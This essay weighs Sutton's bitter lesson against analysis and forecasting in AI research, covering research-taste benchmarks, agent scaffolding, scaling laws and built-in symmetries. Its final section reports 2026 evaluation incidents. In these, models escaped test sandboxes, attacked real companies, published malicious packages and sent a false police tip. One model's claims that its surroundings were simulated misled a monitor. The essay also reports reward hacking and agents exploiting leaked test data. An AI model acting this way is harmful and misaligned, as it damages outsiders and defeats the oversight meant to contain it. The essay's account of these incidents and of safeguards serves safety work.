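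Bansal and colleagues also report that every model underestimates the size of large changes. When the actual change was 2σ, Opus 5.5 predicted 1.2σ on average. But a well-calibrated forecaster who is unsure will also do this, because she keeps her guesses near the average. The reported figures imply that when Opus 5.5 predicts a change of 1σ, the real change averages about 0.8σ, so its predictions are slightly too extreme.

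Some outcomes are easy to predict by thinking about what the data mean. In one competition, the task is to predict whether people who requested a free pizza on Reddit received one. Fable 5.1 proposed telling the program whether the data named the giver, which nearly reveals the answer. Opus 5.5 predicted that the score would rise by 2.96σ, and it rose by 2.75σ. Opus 5.5 predicted other outcomes wrongly. In a contest to identify dog breeds, GPT-6 Astra strengthened a penalty on large weights because it expected this to lower the score. Opus 5.5 predicted a loss of 1.29σ, but the score improved by 1σ.

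The three strongest models made better forecasts when they reasoned for longer. R² for Opus 5.5 rose from 0.35 at the lowest reasoning setting to 0.49 at the highest. All the tasks were small, with runs of at most 15 minutes, and Bansal and colleagues ran each idea only once. They conclude that forecasts can help decide which experiments to run first, but can't replace the experiments.

Forecasting is only part of research taste, because a researcher also has to think of experiments and interpret their results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured these skills together on eight new research problems. A model or a human expert decided what to try, and the same AI coder ran all the experiments. Each attempt had up to 40 hours on one chip. Jaffe and Sherburn paid 24 experts to read up on the subject beforehand and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard.

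The forecast treats taste as a multiplier on computation. A researcher who reaches the expert's final score in 20 hours instead of 40 has twice the expert's taste. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, scored 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a person. In the 1,000-idea case, the forecast multiplies the group's 100 runs by 5.45 on this measure. But the multiplier falls as the budget grows, reaching 1 at 1,000 runs, so a figure measured over 40 hours on one chip may not hold for a laboratory with thousands of chips.

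Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether more thinking between experiments would help. They forced a slightly older model, Opus 5.0, to write at least 200,000 tokens (roughly, pieces of words) before it could sit idle while an experiment ran. The model began to write numerical predictions and list the results that would make it stop an experiment early. It used computation 1.38 times as efficiently as before, but the interval ran from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain. The extra thinking raised the total cost by 53%.

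The strongest human experts used their first experiment to measure how much results varied from run to run, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. The models rarely did this, and Fable 5.1 seldom repeated an experiment with a different random starting point. The experts' measurement was a modest form of analysis, and it protected them against the false successes that accumulate in blind testing.

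### Where taste comes from

Researchers develop taste mostly by watching experiments succeed and fail, and that taste becomes outdated as the field changes. Someone with an excellent sense of what worked in speech recognition in 1990 would need to develop a new one today. Each experiment therefore produces both a result and a slightly better idea of what to try next. This is a strong argument for experiment, and the 1,000-idea example omits it because the forecast in that example never improves.

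Wang and colleagues measured how much records of earlier experiments help a language model predict the results of new ones. They collected 2,653 records of real experiments, which had used about 172,000 chip-hours and covered language model training and the software that runs the models. They then asked a language model to rank experiments it had not seen by their predicted results, and scored its ranking against the true one, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation. The average score was 0.51 without any records and 0.77 with records of earlier experiments in the same setting.

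Records helped much more than extra thinking. In one setting, raising the model's reasoning effort from the lowest level to the highest improved its ranking score only from 0.61 to 0.65, while giving it the records at the lowest effort improved the score to 0.89. Among 13 models, the weakest with records did better than the strongest without them. The models gained more from past trials than from extra reasoning, which gives some support to experiment, but they did so by studying old results before running anything new, which is analysis. Over 24 experiments, the best improvement found by models that started with records from the same setting was 15.8% larger than that found by models that started without any.

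Records can also mislead. One proposed change was a variant of Muon, a method for updating a network's weights. A simple statistical method predicted an improvement because most similar changes had helped in other settings. But the system already used Muon, and the change made it worse. The language model without any records had predicted the loss almost exactly.

Foster and colleagues built forecasting into a research agent. At each step the agent wrote 15 candidate solutions, and a language model chose which one to run. The agent had 24 hours on one chip for each of 20 machine learning problems. On a scale where 1 is the best published result, it averaged 0.684 when it chose candidates at random, 0.711 when the language model chose by reasoning alone, and 0.729 when the language model could first run small pilot experiments. Choosing after a full run of every candidate, without counting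 the extra runs against the 24 hours, gave 0.748. Reasoning alone therefore achieved about 40% of the gain that full runs gave over random choice, and reasoning with pilots about 70%. Both versions needed roughly 15 hours to match the score that random choice reached in 24.

The pilots took time away from full experiments, and the agent that used them was behind early in the run, but they proved worthwhile later. A pilot is an experiment, but the agent runs it to decide whether to run a larger one, so it belongs to both sides of the dispute.

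None of this judgement has to come from humans. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen et al., 2025) tested a language model system that guessed which of two research ideas had worked better. It was right on 64.4% of 45 difficult pairs and beat panels of five human experts who had spent more than 45 minutes on each prediction. With so few pairs, chance could shift that figure by about 14 points either way. If the result holds up, it supports the bitter lesson's claim about human knowledge, although the system beat the experts by forecasting better, not by running more trials.

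### How much scaffolding a research agent needs

Sutton's lesson applies directly to people who build research agents. Many of them surround a language model with scaffolding, a program that tells the model when to propose an idea, which earlier solution to improve and when to start afresh. The scaffolding contains people's knowledge of how to do research. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) tested whether scaffolding still helps by adding or removing one component at a time on past Kaggle competitions, while keeping the model, chip and time limit the same.

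By far the largest gain came from letting the model read files and run code instead of only replying with text. Brilliantov and colleagues then compared four rules for choosing what to work on next. The agent could continue from its latest solution, continue from its best one, balance promising solutions against neglected ones, or start over every time. The largest difference between any two rules was 2.7 percentile points on the human leaderboard, with an interval from −1.4 to 6.6, so no rule was clearly better than the others.

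Next they removed the rules. They gave one agent, called Malena, a single 24-hour session, a few simple tools and an occasional prompt to keep working. Malena won more medals than any of the four rules had. Adding more agents did not help. Three agents working in parallel found better top solutions than one, but they often submitted the wrong solution, and when they could message each other, the share of competitions with a medal fell from 56% to 33%.

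Finally, Brilliantov and colleagues compared Malena with four published systems that have elaborate scaffolding. With the language model GLM 5.2, Malena won medals in 62.5% of competitions, and the best of the others won them in 47.1%. No system significantly outperformed Malena with any of the leading models. One of the elaborate systems came out ahead on average only with Gemma 4, a smaller and weaker model, and the difference was within the margin of error. They say that this echoes the bitter lesson, since hand-written guidance helps weak models and becomes redundant as models improve. The competitions are public, so some models may have seen solutions during training, but on a newer set of scientific problems Malena also matched or beat the two systems they compared it with.

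The result is evidence against human rules for research but not against judgement, which Malena used constantly, according to its logs. It built one general solution, reused its own code and tests, kept trying unusual techniques, and shifted towards fine-tuning as time ran out. Of the four rules, starting afresh every time was the closest to blind trials. It did well early on and then slowed, and it had the largest gap, 6.8 percentile points, between the solution the agent submitted and the best one it had produced. Malena's gap was 1.9 points, probably because it checked every attempt in the same way.

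### Algorithms found by search

Search has also found learning algorithms that no person designed. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, reported the strongest example in *Nature*. A reinforcement learning algorithm needs an update rule, which determines how an agent changes after each experience. People have usually written these rules as equations, as Sutton and his co-authors did with the policy gradient. Oh and colleagues used a neural network as the rule, and let a computer train it:

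1. The rule network starts with random weights, so at first it teaches agents nothing useful.
2. Hundreds of agents, each in its own environment, learn by this shared rule.
3. The system calculates how small changes to the rule network's weights would have affected the agents' rewards, and adjusts the weights in the direction that would have helped.
4. The agents continue with the new rule, and the cycle repeats.

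The agents also make extra predictions, and the rule network, rather than the researchers, determines what they mean. Some turned out to be predictions of large rewards, and others of how varied the agent's own choices would be.

Oh and colleagues trained one version of the rule on 57 Atari games and used it unchanged on two other families of games. They then trained a second version with those games added and tested both versions on three games that neither had seen. The rule matched or beat the best existing algorithms on several difficult benchmarks, and it improved with more varied environments and more experience. It also worked for agents much larger than those used to find it. As the argument by analogy predicts, a search that used far more computation found a better rule than people had designed through laborious trial and error.

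But the search also needs a good deal of mathematics to learn from each of its many trials. In the third step, the system uses calculus to work out which way to change every weight at once, instead of trying random changes and keeping the good ones. People had to design that calculation, and Oh and colleagues used several special techniques to make it practical to run.

*RLDiscover* (2026) describes a search over readable programs. A language model rewrites parts of three standard reinforcement learning algorithms, SAC, PPO and DQN, and the system trains agents with each new version, giving more training time to those that look promising. The resulting programs learned better than the originals, and some completed tasks on which the originals failed. Several features, such as loss functions that adapt during training, recurred across independent searches. Because the programs are readable,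 researchers can study why they work, which is harder with a rule stored in a network's weights.

Not every automated search finds something new. Jaffe and Sherburn labelled 540 solutions that models had submitted and about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs. Every component already existed in the literature. The same was true of the human experts' submissions, so the problems or the 40-hour limit may be why nothing was new.

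### Should research agents analyse before they test?

When AI agents do the research, any rules people build into them for choosing experiments are domain knowledge, so the bitter lesson applies to those rules. Malena's results suggest that such rules already help strong models little.

"Run everything and don't forecast" would be one more rule of this kind. A builder who takes Sutton seriously would let the agent learn from experience how much to think before each experiment, much as AlphaZero learned which moves to examine. How much it learns to think should depend on how much computation an experiment takes. An agent that improves a program by running ten-second tests should probably test most of its ideas. An agent that needs a month of a data centre's time to test each idea should forecast as well as it can, and so far forecasts have helped agents even when an experiment takes only hours.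 The bitter lesson does not settle either case, because it does not address how an agent should divide its computation between thinking and testing.

The people who oversee these agents choose the problem and the score, and a larger search makes mistakes in either more likely to affect the results. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 ideas work and another 5 only exploit a flaw in the score. Testing 100 ideas at random would usually miss all 5. Testing all 1,000 would find every one of them, and they may well rank at the top. More trials therefore give overseers more reason to think in advance about how a score could go wrong.

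In a talk that AI Engineer (2026) summarised, Jiang, of the company Weco, said that the code people gave a research agent had let it see the test data, which leaked into its solutions in 13 different ways. A stricter interface ended the cheating. Jiang compared the starting code's effect on the agent's search to the way a network's architecture biases what it learns. By this comparison, the code is a kind of inductive bias that people supply whether they mean to or not.

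Scores can also be missing. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four of their problems, and Opus 5.0's measured taste fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with only four problems the drop could be due to chance. The model had to build its own test, often from public data chosen as a guess at what the hidden data looked like. An older model mostly reused part of its training data, and results on that data often predicted the real score poorly.

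Much research has no score. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs, while another human researcher would agree on an estimated 77%. Agreement doesn't show which proposals are better, because the researchers could be wrong. More experiments would settle that only if someone first worked out what result would count as success.

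## Why experiments at today's scale can favour the wrong method

An experiment with a clear score can still mislead if it is run at the wrong scale. Sutton writes that building knowledge into an agent "always helps in the short term" but later holds back progress. If he is right, a fair comparison at today's scale will usually favour the method that eventually loses. The bitter lesson therefore counts against the simplest form of the experiment-first norm, which is to try both methods and keep the winner.

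### Two curves that cross

Suppose that method A has expert knowledge built in and method B does not. Let C be the computation spent on training, as a multiple of what the researcher can afford today, and suppose the errors are:

- Method A: 0.20 × C^(−0.05)
- Method B: 0.40 × C^(−0.15)

At C = 1, A makes half as many errors as B, and the researcher could repeat the comparison a hundred times and get the same result. But B's error falls faster as C grows. The errors are equal when C^0.10 = 2, or C = 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If the computation that a fixed budget buys doubles every 18 months, B catches up after ten doublings, or 15 years.

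| Computation (today = 1) | Error of A | Error of B | B's error ÷ A's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/64 | 0.246 | 0.746 | 3.0 |
| 1/8 | 0.222 | 0.546 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 2.0 |
| 1,024 | 0.141 | 0.141 | 1.0 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.5 |

A is the better choice for anyone who needs a working system in the next 15 years, and the comparison at C = 1 correctly favours it. The comparison misleads only about which approach deserves years of development. Even then, the field would lose nothing by using A until the curves cross, provided it could then switch to B without delay or extra work. Sutton's complaint is that it can't, because people who have spent 15 years improving A have not been improving B.

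The researcher can find this out without waiting 15 years by also running each method at C = 1/64 and C = 1/8, which adds only about 14% to the computation used for the runs at C = 1. Each eightfold increase in computation cuts A's error by about 10% and B's by about 27%. If she plots the results with logarithmic scales on both axes, each method's points fall on a straight line, and she can extend the two lines until they meet.

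These experiments take little compute, but someone who only wanted to know which method wins would have no reason to run them. A wins at all three scales, and by the most at the smallest. The small runs are useful only to a researcher who has already worked out by analysis that the slopes matter. Her decision to trust the extended lines also rests on analysis, since none of her runs comes near C = 1,024.

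### How the extrapolation can fail

The crossing point is very sensitive to the difference between the exponents. When B's error is twice A's today, the number of doublings until the curves cross is 1 divided by that difference. A difference of 0.10 gives ten doublings, or 15 years, and 0.05 gives twenty, or 30 years. If chance variation in the smallest runs makes B's error look 2.79 times A's instead of 3.03 times, the estimated difference drops to 0.08, and the estimated crossing moves from 1,024 to about 5,800 times today's computation, almost four years later.

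The lines may also bend. Suppose B can never get below an error of 0.15, perhaps because its training data lack some of the information it needs, and its true error is 0.15 + 0.25 × C^(−0.20). At the three scales she tested, its error would be 0.724, 0.529 and 0.400, all within about 3% of the straight line. If her results vary by 3% from run to run, she can't tell this curve from the straight line. But on this curve B never catches up with A, whose error falls below 0.15 at about 315 times today's computation.

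The formulas leave out other causes of failure. Computation may get cheaper while good training data stay scarce. A learning rate that suits a small run may be wrong for a large one, a problem µP solves for network width. Someone may also improve A in the meantime.

### Scaling laws

Machine learning researchers already plan large training runs by fitting curves of this kind to small ones. A common formula gives the error of a network with N parameters, trained on D units of data, as

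error = a/N^α + b/D^β

where the researchers estimate a, b, α and β from their runs. Training takes computation roughly proportional to N × D, so on a fixed budget a larger network gets less data. The best split follows from a short calculation:

1. Making the network 1% larger reduces the first term by about α%. Paying for this with 1% less data raises the second term by about β%.
2. At the best split these two effects cancel, so the two terms stay in a fixed ratio as the budget grows.
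3. If both terms shrink in proportion to 1/x, then N has to grow as x^(1/α) and D as x^(1/β).
4. The computation C therefore grows as x^(1/α + 1/β), and the error falls as C^(−γ), where γ = αβ/(α + β).

*Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, 2025) applies this formula to networks that predict the energy of a molecule and the forces on its atoms. For the plainest network, α was about 0.28 and β about 0.31, so γ should be about 0.15. Fitting the error directly to the computation gave 0.14. Both estimates come from the same runs, so their agreement shows that the formula is consistent over the range tested, but not that the trend continues beyond it.

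Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*. They trained networks with 5, 30 and 90 million parameters on molecules, fitted a scaling law, and used it to accurately predict the error of a 306-million-parameter network left out of the fit. However, that network was only about three times the size of the largest one in the fit, whereas A and B cross at a thousand times the scale of the largest run.

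Researchers therefore use analysis to plan scaling-law experiments. They use the formula to choose which small runs to make, then use the results to decide which large run is worth paying for, so forecasting again saves computation. Nguyen notes that researchers are still revising the exact form of the laws, and that deep learning has few theories that extrapolate reliably to distant conditions. By contrast, physicists can use the same law of gravity for a falling stone and for the Moon.

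### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

The best-known case in computer vision where the better method changes with scale involves the transformer and convolution, the borderline case of built-in knowledge in Sutton's essay. A transformer is a network in which every part of the input can exchange information with every other part, and it learns from data which exchanges matter. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) describes a vision transformer with very little built-in knowledge of images, which cuts each picture into square patches and treats them much like the words of a sentence.

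Vision transformers did worse than convolutional networks when both were trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million images, so a comparison at that scale alone would have favoured convolution. Both kinds were then trained on parts of a private Google collection of 303 million images. With 9 million images, a vision transformer did much worse than a convolutional network that needed similar computation, but with 90 million or more it did better. Trained on the full collection, the largest vision transformer reached 88.55% accuracy on ImageNet, against 87.54% for a leading convolutional network, and took about a quarter of the computation to train.

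The transformer learned some of the knowledge that is built into convolution. It had to learn a code for each patch's position, and patches close together in the image ended up with similar codes. Hand-designed codes for two-dimensional position did not improve the results. Adding convolutional layers to the front of the transformer helped slightly when computation was limited, but the advantage disappeared in larger models.

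Researchers then improved the convolutional approach. *CoAtNet* (2021) combined convolution with transformer-style attention and reached 88.56% accuracy, matching the large vision transformer with a training set 23 times smaller. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) reported that well-designed convolutional networks matched or outperformed transformers of similar size after training on a large dataset.

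Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, tested the belief that convolution falls behind at the largest scales. They took a convolutional design from about the same time as the first vision transformers, tuned only simple settings such as the learning rate, and trained it on about 4 billion images. It reached 90.3% accuracy after 110,000 hours of computation on Google's TPU-v4 chips, and 90.4% with an additional training technique. They estimated that two vision transformers with accuracies of 90.2% and 90.3% would have needed 120,000 and 130,000 hours on the same chips. The comparison is imperfect because the transformer results came from other groups' papers and a somewhat smaller dataset, and the convolutional design had been optimised for these chips.

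They point out that many earlier studies had compared vision transformers with weak convolutional networks, typically the original 2016 design. The 2020 crossing was therefore real for the networks in that study, but not for convolution and attention in general. Testing at several scales can still mislead researchers if they use a poor version of one of the methods.

Smith and colleagues conclude that their work "reinforces the bitter lesson", because computation and data mattered more than the choice between two sensible designs. But a clear win for transformers, which have less knowledge of images built in, would also have seemed to support the lesson. If either result would do so, the comparison is a weak test of it.

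### Built-in symmetries in science

Science offers a better test, because Sutton names symmetries among the things people should not build in. Rotating a molecule leaves its energy unchanged, while the forces on its atoms rotate with it. A network is equivariant if its outputs are guaranteed to behave this way. A plain network can learn approximately the same behaviour through data augmentation, which here means training it on randomly rotated copies of its examples.

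Kyle Cranmer's example of lattice field theory favours built-in symmetries, but the evidence on molecules and materials is more mixed. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh compared four kinds of network on 34 million molecules. The errors below come from their fitted curves. A PFLOP is 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations.

| Network | Built-in geometry | Exponent γ | Error at 1 PFLOP | Error at 100 PFLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
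| Plain | No rotational symmetry | 0.142 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| EGNN | Arrows that turn with the molecule | 0.173 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles, which rotation leaves unchanged | 0.255 | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| eSEN | More detailed shapes that turn with the molecule | 0.403 | 0.70 | 0.11 |

The curves for GemNet-OC and eSEN cross at about 12 PFLOPs, so a comparison at 1 PFLOP would have favoured the method that does worse at larger scale. But the method that does better at larger scale is the network with the most elaborate symmetry, and the plain network falls further behind as computation grows. Training the plain network on rotated copies of the data did not improve its scaling exponent. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh conclude that researchers should not leave a network to discover basic symmetries, especially at scale, which is the opposite of Sutton's advice.

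Their plain network may be another weak baseline. They could not train standard transformers stably, so they used a simple graph network, which passes messages between neighbouring atoms and got worse when they added layers. Kreiman and colleagues did train a standard transformer on molecules from the same collection, giving it only the atoms' coordinates and types and a few overall properties such as charge. With a billion parameters, it was competitive with a physics-based network trained on the same data with the same amount of computation. In its early layers, the attention between atoms fell off with roughly the square of the distance, as electrical forces do.

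Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, scaled up another network without built-in rotational symmetry, PET, to 730 million parameters. On a test of how well models identify stable materials, it scored 0.924, against 0.925 for eSEN. On a separate set of molecular tests, a smaller PET had lower energy errors than eSEN in all seven groups and lower force errors in five. PET needed more passes through the training data, but each pass took less computation. In the materials test, Bigi and colleagues also averaged PET's predictions over many rotations, which restored some of the symmetry the network lacked.

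Bigi and colleagues also estimated on paper which symmetries a network could reasonably learn from altered copies of its examples. They assumed that the energy changes noticeably when an atom moves by about 0.1 ångström (a hundred-millionth of a millimetre). For an atom 4 ångströms from the centre, covering every orientation then takes 4π × 4² / 0.1², or about 20,000 copies, which a large dataset can supply. The energy also stays the same when the atoms are listed in a different order, but thirty neighbouring atoms have 30! possible orders, or about 10³², so they kept that symmetry built into the network.

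This is useful for deciding what to build in before running any experiments, but it overestimates the difficulty, because a network can generalise without seeing every copy. Kreiman and colleagues report that their transformer learned that the order of the atoms doesn't matter, though they still recommend building this in because it is easy.

The closest real counterparts to methods A and B are two transformers, one of them equivariant, that Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) trained to predict how solid objects move and collide, in *Does equivariance matter at scale?* From 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ operations, the equivariant network's error was about half the plain one's, but it fell slightly more slowly with compute, with an exponent of 0.236 against 0.268. If those figures are exact, the plain network would catch up at about 10²⁷ operations, a hundred million times the largest run in the study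 and about a hundred times what the largest language models had used by then.

The slopes are uncertain, with 95% intervals of 0.212 to 0.267 for the equivariant network and 0.213 to 0.284 for the plain one. The equivariant network might therefore have the steeper slope, in which case the curves never cross. Brehmer and colleagues declined to extrapolate. Their operation count also does not account for how efficiently computers run each model, and two of their models with the same count could differ tenfold in training time. At these slopes, ten times the computation cuts the error by a factor of about 1.8, so an implementation ten times slower could lose nearly all of a twofold lead in error.

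The equivariant network's advantage depends on whether data or computation is scarce. In the same study, the plain network did much worse when training data were limited, but it closed the gap when it could train for thousands of passes on rotated and shifted examples. *Measuring the Symmetry--Data Exchange Rate* (2026) similarly finds, on a small artificial problem, that built-in symmetry helps when data are the limit and makes no difference or hurts when computation or memory is.

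Some researchers have moved away from built-in symmetry. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) cites AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules and dropped AlphaFold 2's symmetry constraint. AlphaFold 3's designers and others got similar accuracy from augmentation, with simpler code and less computation. *Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties* (2026) reports that PET also matches or beats symmetric networks on properties other than energy, for which exact symmetry requires especially heavy computation. In particle physics, Breso-Pla, Greif and colleagues found that a network with built-in symmetries and one that learned from large-scale pre-training performed about equally well on three difficult tasks.

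The tutorial *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026) grants that the bitter lesson may have held in two prominent examples, but calls general rules for or against built-in symmetry unhelpful. That seems right. The bitter lesson is a reason to suspect that a plain method will improve faster with scale, but in these studies the plain method sometimes improved more slowly, and nobody could have known which would happen without measuring it.

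### Exploratory and confirmatory experiments

Defenders of experiment can reply that the comparison at C = 1 was a bad experiment, and that the remedy is better experiments, not fewer. This reply is easier to judge if we distinguish experiments that produce ideas from experiments that test them.

Herrmann, Lange and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position*, a paper on empirical research in machine learning, that most experiments in the field are exploratory, although researchers present them as confirmatory. Exploratory research is an open-ended search for patterns and hypotheses where little is known, while confirmatory research starts with a hypothesis and tests it with a study that could refute it. A researcher invents a method, tries it on a few datasets, and reports that it beats alternatives that she knows less well and has tuned less carefully. In one neutral comparison of methods for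 predicting survival times, almost any method could take almost any rank, depending on the choice of datasets, measure of success and way of combining results.

They recommend more comparative studies whose authors have no stake in the winner, know all the methods about equally well, and fix the design in advance. They also want replications, and exploratory work that tries to understand a method instead of showing that it wins. They do not draw a sharp line between exploratory work and comparative studies, and they warn that a statistical test cannot make up for a badly designed experiment. Repeating the comparison of A and B at C = 1 would make A's win statistically certain without showing which method wins at C = 1,024.

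In 2026, Nguyen adopted the distinction between exploratory and confirmatory work. He thinks exploratory work predominates because neural networks are too complicated for precise predictions, so researchers start from a result they can reproduce and explore from there. He counts scaling laws among the few exceptions. Kreiman and colleagues came close to a confirmatory experiment when they tested their prediction on a network they had left out of the fit, since the prediction could have failed.

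The researcher with methods A and B can also write down what she expects before a run at C = 8. If B follows the straight line, its error will be 0.293. If B has a floor at 0.15, its error will be 0.315. The gap is about 7%, so even if her results vary by 3% from run to run, a few repeats should distinguish the two cases. Without the prediction, she would see only that A had the lower error again, at 0.180.

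The empiricist is right that the crossing curves do not justify replacing experiment with theory. Theory cannot yet supply the exponents, so researchers have to measure the slopes in trials. Better trials also corrected the verdict on convolution. A researcher can measure a slope without knowing why it has that value, so even the middle version of the norm, which puts trials before explanations, can survive if "trials" means runs at several scales.

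The strong version of the preference for experiment fails because a researcher who skips theorising has no reason to compare how quickly the methods improve with scale while A keeps winning. She could routinely test at three scales without thinking about it each time. But she would still have to work out whether to vary data or computation, whether to measure operations or hours, and whether her version of the losing method is a fair one. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh tested at several scales, as did Kreiman and colleagues, but the two groups reached opposite conclusions about plain networks because they had chosen different scales.

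Better experiments also cost money, and some curves cross only at scales that a group can't afford to test. Brehmer and colleagues would have needed a hundred million times their largest budget to see whether their curves meet. A researcher choosing between the two kinds of network without that evidence must rely partly on an argument about untested scales, such as *The Bitter Lesson*.

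## What changes when the experiment can do harm

In nearly all the experiments described so far, a failure harms only the people who ran them, and Sutton's evidence comes from experiments of the same kind. A researcher who extrapolates two curves wrongly and picks the worse network wastes some months and some computation. Deep Blue's builders could lose a game, look for the weakness and play again. When a speech recogniser got a word wrong, its test score fell slightly.

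*Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* points out that Sutton's four fields also have goals that are easy to express as a number. The rules of chess have no gaps, so a program that finds a strange way to win has still won, but an agent that finds a strange way to score well at office work may have falsified the records. Safe behaviour is harder to score than chess. *Toward a public science of model behavior* gives the example of a conversation about mental health with a vulnerable user, which has no agreed correct answer.

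Sutton's cases therefore show computation beating human knowledge where people could count wins, repeat trials easily and ignore the consequences of losing. None of the trials did damage, so the cases are no evidence about how well trial and error works when a trial can do harm.

### When trial and error teaches

People learn from a failed trial only if they see the failure. They also need to be able to undo it, or the lesson comes too late to prevent lasting damage. And the trial has to be contained so that it doesn't harm people who never agreed to it. Stockfish's testing system meets all three conditions. It records every lost game, the developers drop changes that lose, and the games affect nobody outside the project.

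A model in training or under test also seems to meet them as long as it stays on its developer's computers, but in 2026 several models did not stay there.

### Tests that reached real systems

Developers test how well a new model can attack computer systems so that they can choose safeguards before releasing it. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model has to break into a machine on a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Testers turn off the usual safeguards against hacking to measure what the model itself can do.

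On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. Anthropic's longer September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, added a fourth incident, from January, that the first review had missed.

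Anthropic assumed the exercises were sealed and told the models they had no internet access. But a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the exercises, had left the connection open without either company knowing. In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real company, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs, copying user data and deleting records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, and 15 real systems installed it in about an hour. An internal research model broke into another company's application, then stopped when it concluded the target was real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

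The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, gave Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, as was then its usual practice. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in these tests.

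In October Anthropic disclosed some milder cases. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that submitted a sensitive form on a real website or got around a restriction to reach data, sometimes on sites run by US government agencies. Anthropic judged the impact minimal. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, and on 18 July the model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. Such an exercise makes sense only if acting on a random web page is harmless.

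Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first signs of the July incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out what it now asks of testers:

- They confirm before every evaluation that the environment is sealed.
- They have the model try to escape, under close supervision and without internet access, before the real runs begin.
- They check that each exercise has a solution, since a model that can't reach its target often looks for another way.
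- They phrase limits as instructions, such as not to use the internet, because a description of the environment may turn out to be false.
- They run a live monitor that can end the exercise and alert a person.

*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations after finding the milder cases.

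### How far the tests met the conditions

Anthropic did not find the April incidents until July, or the January one until August. The first two affected organisations it managed to reach had noticed nothing. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Philadelphia's police complained that nobody told them about the false tip for months.

Before July, Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests live but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. A sample could easily miss the harmful runs because they were so rare. Of the 141,006 runs in the first review, six entered real systems. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including any of them, and a sample of 10,000 about a 36% chance.

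Reading the right transcript might not have been enough either. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads a model's written reasoning and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted this.

Whether people can undo a failure depends on where it happens. Developers save copies of a model as they train it. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was learning to earn rewards without doing its tasks, a fault known as reward hacking. The company discarded three days of training, changed the training tasks and resumed from an earlier copy. Trial and error worked in this case because the company could undo the failure. But once a malicious package has run on 15 systems, nobody can undo that. The repository's security software removed the package after about an hour, but by then the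 model had obtained a security company's credentials and used them.

Containment failed in two ways. Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, and the configuration was wrong. OpenAI's environment was isolated as intended, but its models got out through an unknown flaw.

Running more trials makes all this worse. In the example of 1,000 ideas, testing everything eventually found every good idea, and a bad one wasted only a run. If each run instead has a 1 in 20,000 chance of harming an outsider, someone who does ten runs can ignore the risk, but over 141,000 independent runs the chance of at least one such harm is about 99.9%. The real runs were not independent. Four of the six harmful ones hit the same company through the same fault, and faults shared by many runs make failures cluster.

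### Whether a hazard review would have caught the mistake

A hazard analysis is an attempt to work out before a test how it could cause harm and what would prevent that. For the Irregular exercises, it might have begun with the assumption that kept the test safe, which was that the model could not reach the internet. The next step is to suppose that it could. A model instructed to attack, without its usual safeguards, would then be on the open internet. That is bad enough to justify checking the connection, and the check is quick.

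Anthropic reached much the same view afterwards, writing that careful validation of every access path beforehand would have helped to reveal the problem sooner. Such a check is a contained experiment that takes little effort, but testers need analysis to pick it out from the thousands of things they could check.

This is easier to see in hindsight. Everything inside the exercises was fictional, so a reviewer who asked only what the model might damage there would have approved them. In April Anthropic began a company-wide effort to harden its defences and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. But by its own account, its effort to contain and monitor its models overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners.

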